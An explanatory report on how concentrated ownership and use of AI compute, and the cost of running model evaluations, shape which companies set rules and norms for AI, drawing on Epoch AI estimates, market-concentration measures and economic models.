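# How control of AI compute shapes who sets the rules for AI

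## Compute, model access and what it means to set a norm

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. A handful of companies own most of it, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use a large part of it. A company that controls the chips, or the models that need them, may be able to influence how others test AI, who learns what models do in use, how safe a model must be before release, and what laws and standards require. These are all matters of norms, which are rules or shared expectations about building, testing or releasing AI, whether or not they are law.

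### Training a model and running it

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them to text. Training sets the weights. A computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual token, then slightly adjusts every weight to make the correct prediction more likely. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them.

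Both jobs consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and the unit for counting them is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that engineers still use:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens that pass through the model. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight coding model, derives the factor of six. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many, or 4N.

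The runs of Kaplan and colleagues supply an example. Their largest models had about 1.5 billion weights, and their standard schedule was 250,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That makes 131 billion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (1.31 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in about two weeks. (D counts all the text processed, including repeats. The dataset held about 23 billion tokens, so a run of that length went through it nearly six times.) At 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the US government told developers in 2023 to start reporting, the same machine would need more than 3,000 years. Ten thousand such machines would need just under four months, which is why frontier training takes place in buildings full of chips working in parallel.

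Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is its number of parameters. Training takes about 6N, so use overtakes training in total compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it did in training. Popular services accumulate tokens quickly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites company estimates that inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and about 90% of the equivalent workload at Amazon's cloud business. Whoever controls compute therefore has power over the daily use of AI as well as its creation.

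The formula is harder to apply to newer training methods. Some models activate only a fraction of their weights for each token, and engineers then count only the active ones, as in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026). Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores, requires additional computation. For each token of an answer, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass to write it, another through a reference model, and the usual 6N to learn from it, or about 10N in total if the reference model is the same size. Two engineers can therefore report different totals for the same model in good faith, which becomes awkward once a law bases duties on that total.

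### From chips to applications

An AI product depends on several layers of suppliers. Nvidia and a few other firms design the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Data centres house thousands of chips and provide power, cooling and fast networks. The largest data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and most of them rent out capacity as cloud computing. Developers use the capacity to train and serve models, and application companies build products on top of those models.

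One firm can occupy several layers. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains frontier models and sells applications that use them, while a start-up may own only its app. In 2023 *What is “compute”, and why does it matter?*, a primer from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described two options for such a start-up. It could obtain credits or a contract from a large technology firm, or it could build on a hosted model whose developer has its own cloud partner. Either way, the start-up depends on a cloud provider, directly or through the model's developer.

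Access to models takes two main forms. Most customers send requests over the internet, through an interface called an API, to a model that the developer runs. The developer can record the requests, change the model or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on other hardware, where the developer can do none of these things. Running the copy still requires chips, though, so its user may depend on a cloud provider instead of the developer.

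### Why compute gives leverage

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry, make the fullest case for using compute to govern AI. They argue that, unlike the other inputs to AI, compute can be detected, withheld and measured, and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Large compute clusters are hard to hide because of their size. By their calculation, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. Outsiders can find such a site, but they need its operator to tell them who is using the chips and what they are running. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note that the operator can learn a fair amount without reading customers' data. For instance, inference needs constant internet traffic to reach users, while training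 usually draws on data stored on site.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy for one user is also unavailable to the next. Published data and algorithms are much harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also easy to quantify because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good unit for a research team's talent. Only one or two firms can carry out some steps in the chip supply chain, and a newcomer cannot quickly replace them. ASML's most advanced machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

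Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that results, as follows.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

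These are judgements, not measurements. Several of the authors, including the first named, worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues call the suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy". The physical facts are easy to check, but it is more debatable whether they make compute a good tool of public policy, and the authors' employers are relevant to that question.

The paper lists three things that policymakers can do with these properties: see who is building what, steer capacity towards some projects, and enforce rules by cutting off violators. None of this requires a state, and the paper's definition of "policymaker" includes decision-makers at AI companies and standards bodies. A cloud company can see how much capacity each customer uses, decide who gets scarce chips first, and close an account under its terms of service. A government needs legal authority to do what the company does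 by contract, and it may well need the company to carry out the order.

The leverage has limits. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. Some specialised models also needed relatively little compute to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will keep costing more to train for as long as more compute brings better results. If they are right, control of compute gives strong influence over norms for the newest models, but weakening influence over norms for abilities that are a few years old.

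### Governance power and market share

Governance power is the ability to make others follow or accept a norm because one controls something they need. Market share is a poor measure of it. A supplier with most of the sales may have little governance power if its customers can easily leave, while a smaller supplier may have a lot over the single developer whose training run is on its machines. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, calls concentration "not merely a competition issue". It says concentrated power is at its worst when the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change provider or obtain a review, and these warning signs are more useful here than sales figures.

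Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) starts from Robert Dahl's formula, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Control of compute can work that way, but often nobody gives an order. The political economist Susan Strange called this less visible kind structural power, which she defined in 1988 as "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). It comes from control over security, production, credit or knowledge, and compute belongs most obviously under production. A university group that drops an experiment because it cannot get the chips is subject to structural power, even if no company knew that the experiment existed.

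Gwynn reports a standing criticism that Strange's theory disregards international regimes, the agreed rules and institutions through which states deal with each other. This omission matters for a study of norms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) partly addresses it by treating governance itself as a form of structural power, since rules on auditing, liability or procurement also determine who may deploy AI and at what cost. On that view, regulators and the owners of compute have structural power over each other.

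Agenda-setting is power over which questions come up for decision. Lukes credits the idea to Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who wrote that a group has power when it "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts", whether or not it means to. Lukes adds that the powerful may also shape what people want, so that no grievance ever forms. This is very hard to demonstrate, but agenda-setting is at least partly testable because researchers can look for grievances that never became public issues, as Bachrach and Baratz told them to. For AI, this means finding people who wanted to run a test but could not get the money or access, since a test that nobody ran leaves no results to study.

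Guzzini (1993) proposed keeping "power" for what agents do and using "governance" for effects that no particular agent brings about. Concentrated compute has many such effects. The AI Now Institute describes one that the researcher Sara Hooker named the hardware lottery, in which research ideas win because they suit the available chips and software. Chip makers and cloud owners may profit from the outcome, but that doesn't mean they imposed it.

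### Four routes from compute to norms

The most direct way to shape safety norms through compute is to pay for the evidence behind them. These norms depend on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Running the tests takes compute, so those who can pay for it choose which questions get answered. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that control over large-scale compute shapes who can build, evaluate and take part in AI. The paper reports on a workshop about openness and relies on earlier research for this point.

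The developer of a closed model can limit what outsiders can check, even if they have plenty of chips, by refusing them an account, capping their requests or keeping the weights to itself. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats such technical barriers, like written rules, as instruments of governance.

A company's practices can also become a model for rules. Frontier developers tend to meet new problems first and to write down how they handle them, for instance in safety frameworks, which link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A legislator or standards committee with nothing else to work from may borrow the text. Sastry and colleagues say that Google and OpenAI, as early investors in large training runs, played a significant part in shaping the first norms for language models. However, they make this point in a single sentence and do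 not try to separate the effect of having the chips from the effects of the companies' researchers or publicity.

Finally, a cloud company or a developer can refuse service. Sastry and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a developer must submit audit results before a cloud company provides the capacity for a large deployment. They would rather not leave the decision to the cloud company, because its profits give it a reason to approve too much. They also say that, as of early 2024, compute providers did not seem to be using their position for political or ideological purposes. It is easy to show that a company could refuse service, but showing that it has done so to impose a norm requires evidence about particular cases.

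The first question about each route is whether the power rests on compute or on something else. One test is to imagine that a rival received the same chips tomorrow. If the influence would pass to the rival, it rests on compute; otherwise it rests on talent, revenue, reputation or law. A developer that withholds its model's weights would lose little of the power that gives it, since it would still hold the weights and the legal right to keep them secret. The owners of PyTorch, a widely used software toolkit for building models, are a similar case. Smith and colleagues describe them as shaping the field's default designs and benchmarks, and they do so on other people's chips.

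Governments, customers and employees can sometimes override a company's power over compute. In October 2022 the US government barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, regardless of what the chip companies preferred. Customers can exert quieter pressure if they are able to move to another cloud. Sastry and colleagues recall that protests by Google staff, who owned none of the company's chips but had skills it needed, led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military contract.

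## Who owns and uses AI compute, and why it concentrates

### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers, all American, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that they held 71% of it at the end of 2025, the latest date for which it had final figures, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

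Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips by dividing chip makers' reported revenue by estimated prices. It then converts the different chips to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

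Working out who bought the chips is harder. Nvidia does not publish a customer list, but it has said that the largest cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half divides, and Epoch AI checks their estimates against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom. This seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%. It assigns Google and Amazon the chips they design for themselves, and assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers.

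The results are rough. Most of the 90% ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two, and the totals include chips that have arrived but are not yet running. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had double-counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total. But the five companies would still hold a majority even if the estimates contained much larger errors. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. For the five companies' share to fall from 71% to half, Epoch AI would have to have missed about 8 million owned by others, or wrongly credited the five with about 4 million.

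The Chinese figure is less certain because it leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI added an estimate of smuggling to its data at the end of April, after publishing the 5% figure. It doubted that smuggling could close much of the gap, since reports pointed to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and the gap runs to millions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count compute by location instead of owner and report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10% in China. Location matters to a government that wants to inspect or seize chips, while a developer looking for chips to rent cares more about who owns them.

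It is unclear whether the hyperscalers' share kept rising in 2026. Nvidia said its sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers in the quarter ending in January. But Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter. Not all of that will stay with Google, because Anthropic planned to buy TPUs of its own in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

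### Who uses them

The companies that run AI models often use chips owned by another company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips, which they share with advertising systems and, at Google, with cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives the following estimates of the compute each lab was using at the end of 2025. The last two columns divide the medians by two different totals and are used in the calculation further below.

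| Lab | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five labs | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

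OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows how to estimate the number of chips from the power. An installed H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so it uses about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's mix of old and new chips averages about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, so 1.9 gigawatts corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bill gives 1.64 million.

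The other labs are harder to measure. The main source for Anthropic is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or may pay less for Amazon's and Google's chips. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how the parent company divides its chips, so its estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. The list covers only American developers so far.

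The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) concluded that these labs probably used less than half of the world's compute. Whether the newer medians are consistent with that depends on how long a chip takes to go from sale to use. If it takes three months, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, the world had 12 million and the labs used 51%. Installation times at the cloud company CoreWeave fell from about three months to weeks during 2025, which favours the lower share, although Nvidia may book a sale some time before the cloud company receives the hardware.

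The remaining chips serve many other purposes. Meta uses chips to select the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, and about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Smaller developers, open-weight models, video generation, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

Owning chips does not guarantee a leading model or enough customers. At the end of 2025 Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, and was still spending heavily to catch up. SpaceXAI built its Colossus 1 data centre for its own models and then agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic could afford this because its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. Its access to these chips, and so at least part of the power that comes with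 its compute, therefore depends on its customers.

### How concentrated is the market?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

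Suppose the market consists of the compute that the five labs use. Their shares of the 6.1 million then give

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200,

about the score of a market with four or five equal firms, and well over the line. Now suppose the market is all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. The same labs, with the same chips, contribute

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325.

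If no other user was larger than SpaceXAI, the other users' squared shares would add at most about 240 points to the five labs' 325, and the total would stay below 600. Microsoft or Amazon may be larger, though, since Epoch AI does not know how much compute they use for their own models. If the world total were 12 million, the five labs would contribute about 580 points instead of 325.

Counting by owner gives a different answer again. Google owns about 25% of the world's compute, Meta about 10%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together about 36%. These five hyperscalers would add at least about 1,150 points to the index, the minimum being the case where Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have equal shares. Studies that agree on the number of chips can therefore find AI compute highly concentrated or quite dispersed, depending on how they count it.

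Competition lawyers define a market by asking what customers could switch to if the price rose. A hospital that wants to run a small model can use chips from almost any cloud, so its market is wide. A developer that needs a hundred thousand connected chips for one training run cannot use capacity scattered across thousands of small data centres, or chips that another company has booked for three years. It also cannot use Meta's chips unless Meta decides to rent them out. The market for large training runs is therefore much smaller than the world's total compute, though nobody has published good figures for it.

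The right market to measure also depends on which norm is at issue. If the question is whose safety framework other developers copy, the frontier labs are the relevant group, and 2,200 is a fair starting point. If the question is who could refuse capacity to a developer, the owners of the compute matter more. The index is also weaker here because it treats firms as independent. It counts Anthropic as a separate company with 19% of the labs' compute, even though other companies owned nearly all of those chips and wrote the contracts for them.

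### Why training favours large developers

Training is a fixed cost that a developer pays once, however many people use the model. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run whose size it knows, for Grok 4 by xAI (now SpaceXAI), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have very likely taken place, but Epoch has little data on closed models since early 2025.

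A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips would cost roughly $680 million. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed, the run takes about 350 million chip-hours. The total assumes a price of $1.95 an hour, which is Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a fivefold rise in compute over a year raises the cost of the largest runs nearly fourfold.

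The final training run is only a small part of what it costs to compete. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, when roughly half its capacity went to research and training. If cost is proportional to capacity, that half cost about $8 billion. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A newcomer with $680 million might train a model at the scale of Grok 4 using known methods, but it could not pay for the failed attempts involved in developing new ones.

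Fixed costs create returns to scale because a larger developer can spread them over more customers. In symbols, the average cost per user is

F/Q + c,

where F is the fixed cost, Q is the number of users and c is the cost of serving one more. OpenAI has around a billion users, so $8 billion of research and training comes to about $8 per user per year. A rival that spent as much with 100 million users would have to recover $80 from each. There is a second kind of return to scale, the one that Kaplan and colleagues measured: a larger training run makes a better model. The two reinforce each other, since a better model attracts more users, who help to pay for a larger run.

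A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more could, as with water pipes in a town. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, rejects that label for the AI industry and describes the industry as highly innovative despite its few players. It warns that breaking up or restraining the leaders could raise prices and lower quality in the long run, because the prospect of market power encourages firms to innovate. The usage figures support the article's rejection of the label to the extent that no lab has even a third of the five labs' combined compute. But even a market far from monopoly, with five developers, can leave very few companies able to set the terms for everyone else.

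The economist John Sutton explained why a growing market may keep so few firms. A sunk cost is money that a company cannot recover if it leaves a market, such as what it spent on electricity for a finished training run. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton distinguished sunk costs that technology determines, such as the price of a minimum-sized factory, from those that companies choose, such as advertising and research.

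A simple model shows the difference. Let customers spend a total of S, and let N identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce. In a standard version of this model each firm earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost F. New firms enter until that profit only just covers F, so

N = √(S/F).

If the market grows fourfold and F stays the same, the number of firms, N, doubles. If the growth leads each firm to spend four times as much on quality, F also grows fourfold and N does not change. Sutton argued that this happens wherever extra spending wins over enough customers, because any firm that doesn't match the spending loses them. In twenty food and drink industries across six countries, he found that larger markets were less concentrated where companies advertised little, but that this pattern did not hold where they advertised heavily.

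AI looks more like the heavily advertised industries. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, and Anthropic reportedly doubled its spending from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters. Meta offered researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". These spending increases do not prove Sutton's mechanism, since a lone developer might also spend more if making models larger kept improving them. Meta is better evidence because it increased its spending after falling behind, as a firm in Sutton's model would.

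His argument applies to the best models. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level. Customers satisfied with last year's abilities therefore have many more suppliers, and open-weight models increase the number further.

### Cheap capital and long leases

High costs are a bigger obstacle for companies that depend on investors than for the hyperscalers, which for years did not need to raise money. West (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, says that Big Tech's revenues long paid for most AI infrastructure, and that the companies were trying to maintain their dominance in cloud computing. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that their financial resources let them absorb short-term losses while they look for profitable products. A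 start-up with the same losses has to persuade investors every year or two that they will get their money back.

This advantage was shrinking by 2026. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper on how governments should prepare for a financial crisis caused by AI investment, reports that the five hyperscalers expected to make about $700 billion in capital investments that year. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. West points to growing reliance on complex and opaque financial instruments. But Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. So far, a developer with fast-growing revenue has been able to get the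 money without an advertising business.

Long leases keep capacity with the same companies. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under contracts that last several years. The owner gets a dependable income, which helps it borrow for the next data centre, and the tenant gets a discount and a guaranteed supply. Anyone who arrives later has to compete for the remaining chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and in the first months of 2026 the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30%. Tenants that had fixed their price in 2025 avoided that increase, but universities and small developers renting by the hour had to pay it.

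### How far concentration could go

Epoch AI's May 2026 article includes what it calls a naïve illustration of the future. OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's operating compute. They multiply their capacity by four each year, as OpenAI had been doing, while the world total triples. Their share after t years is then

20% × (4/3)ᵗ.

The share rises from 20% to 27% after one year, 36% after two and 47% after three. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Soon afterwards the formula gives more than 100%, which is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must stop holding before then.

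The starting point is reasonable, since the September medians give the two companies 18% of the world total if that total is 16 million H100-equivalents, or 24% if it is 12 million. The result depends mostly on how fast the companies' capacity grows relative to the world total. OpenAI forecast at least 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts would mean growth of about 2.5 times a year in power. Allowing for more efficient chips, that is perhaps 3.3 times a year in computing capacity. If the world total still triples each year, the two companies' share would take more than six years to double. But growth in the world total may be slowing as well. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and if this continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The companies' share would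 then grow by about a third a year, as in the original projection.

One obstacle is the supply of chips. The two companies use a fifth of the world's compute, so they can still grow by outbidding other users. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as factories and data centres add capacity. Continuing to quadruple would then require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, even after allowing for cheaper chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

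Competitors could also hold the share down. Google owns more compute than any other company and could give DeepMind more of it, though use would then concentrate at DeepMind instead. Customers might move to open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Epoch AI describes these models as not too far behind in quality, and many companies can host them.

The boom could also end. Investors often compare it with the building of the American railways, which led to a financial panic in 1873. Fortune (2026) reports that until recently they were reassured that large technology companies were paying for much of the AI boom out of profits, whereas the railways had relied on outside money. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, expects a crash to strengthen the leading firms' hold. His article *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) warns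 that a railway-style bust could let those firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A crash might instead loosen the leading firms' hold by making chips cheap and scattering their staff.

The split between owners and users gives this argument some support. After a crash, a developer that rents compute would still owe payments on leases it signed during the boom, and investors might no longer cover its losses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would lose rental income but could rely on their other businesses, and they already own the data centers where the weakened developers renting from them run their models. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also predicts that the benefits will spread less widely than after earlier booms, whether the owners stay profitable or consolidate after a bust. It describes open-weight models as a possible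 exception, since people could keep using them after the companies that made them failed.

The owners' ability to withstand a crash is less certain than it was in 2024. The more they borrow to build data centres for a few large tenants, the more the failure of one tenant would hurt them. Oracle looks more exposed than Google because Oracle mainly rents out its AI chips. A crash could therefore drive some owners out of the market too, leaving the richest with an even larger share.

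Whether regulators could stop the takeovers would depend partly on how they defined the market. If Google bought Anthropic, for instance, the Herfindahl index for the five labs would rise by about 1,000 points, from 2,200 to 3,200. Under the 2023 guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. If they defined the market as all the compute in the world, the same purchase would add about 150 points to an index that was probably below 600, so the presumption would not apply.

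## What it costs to test models, and who shapes the rankings

A developer that tests its own model pays for chips and electricity, while an outsider who tests a closed model pays the developer's price for every token. The outsider must then get people to notice the result. Large developers have an advantage both in testing and in getting results noticed, and compute explains only part of it.

### The bill for one evaluation

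Most evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Older benchmarks consist mostly of questions with short answers. Newer ones test agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent can use more than a million tokens on a single task.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group that promotes sharing evaluation results, added up the costs of testing in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a research project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs to test nine models on nine benchmarks. The average run cost about $1.84, but costs vary enormously between tests and between agents.

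| Test | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model, 42 sets of questions | $85–$10,926 in fees |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, general research tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers to reproduce | about $9,500 |
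| HAL | Nine models, nine benchmarks | about $40,000 |

In PaperBench, each attempt to reproduce a paper costs about $400 in fees for OpenAI's o1 model, so 20 papers cost $8,000. A second model grades the work against 8,316 criteria for $66 a paper, or $1,320 in all. Rented chips bring the total to roughly $9,500.

These prices cover one attempt at each task, but agents' results vary between attempts. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight attempts. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, the second figure would be less than 2% (0.6⁸). The agent must therefore be more reliable on some tasks than on others, and evaluators can't tell which from a single run. Running each task eight times would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000 and the cost of a PaperBench evaluation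 to more than $75,000.

These sums are small for a frontier developer. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, and $320,000 is between 0.3% and 0.6% of that. That estimate looks low for 2026. A run on the scale of Grok 4 costs roughly $680 million, which would reduce the share to 0.05%. OpenAI's cloud bill averaged nearly $1.9 million an hour in 2025, so $320,000 would have bought it about ten minutes of compute. For a university group, though, one GAIA run can cost more than a doctoral student's annual travel budget.

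By contrast, testing a small scientific model can cost far more than training it. Evaluating one new design on The Well, a benchmark of physics simulations, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each on an H100, while training the design once may take a single 12-hour run.

Spending more does not guarantee a better evaluation. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and solved 28.5% of the tasks, while another cost $1,686 and solved 57.6%. Much of the difference comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In one comparison, the choice of agent set-up changed the cost of identical tasks by a factor of 33. Tests can also be faulty. In the original τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. More chips do not replace the skilled people needed to find such errors.

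### Why agent benchmarks are hard to shrink

Much of a question-and-answer benchmark is redundant, because most models get the easy questions right and most fail the hardest. A small subset of the questions can distinguish between models almost as well as the full set. Stanford's HELM cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022. Researchers later found that they could cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and get almost the same ranking.

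MMLU, a test of about 14,000 exam questions, can be shortened just as well. Estimating a model's score from 100 random questions gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Researchers reduced the error to about 2% by choosing the 100 questions carefully. They used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. This let them keep the most informative questions and predict how a model would answer the rest.

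Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so its standard error is already as high as 7 points. Each task is long and can't be shortened without changing what it measures, and the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The best method that Hugging Face found keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, which reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking. There is no general method for reducing the cost of benchmarks that require the agent to train its own models, such as MLE-Bench.

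Safety work needs more than an accurate ranking. An evaluator deciding whether a model has crossed some level of danger needs its actual success rate, which a ranking doesn't provide. The filter also drops tasks that no agent has yet completed, because they don't help rank today's models, but one of those tasks might have revealed a dangerous new ability. The cheap methods are therefore least useful for the tests that matter most to release decisions.

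Some of the expense is avoidable. A developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same test because the others published only a final score. If each released full records of its runs in a common format, as the EvalEval Coalition proposes, the next group could spend its money on a new question.

### Whether falling prices solve the problem

According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. A newer one needed 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year. If evaluation costs also fell five- to tenfold a year,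 the $320,000 comparison would cost between $32,000 and $64,000 a year later.

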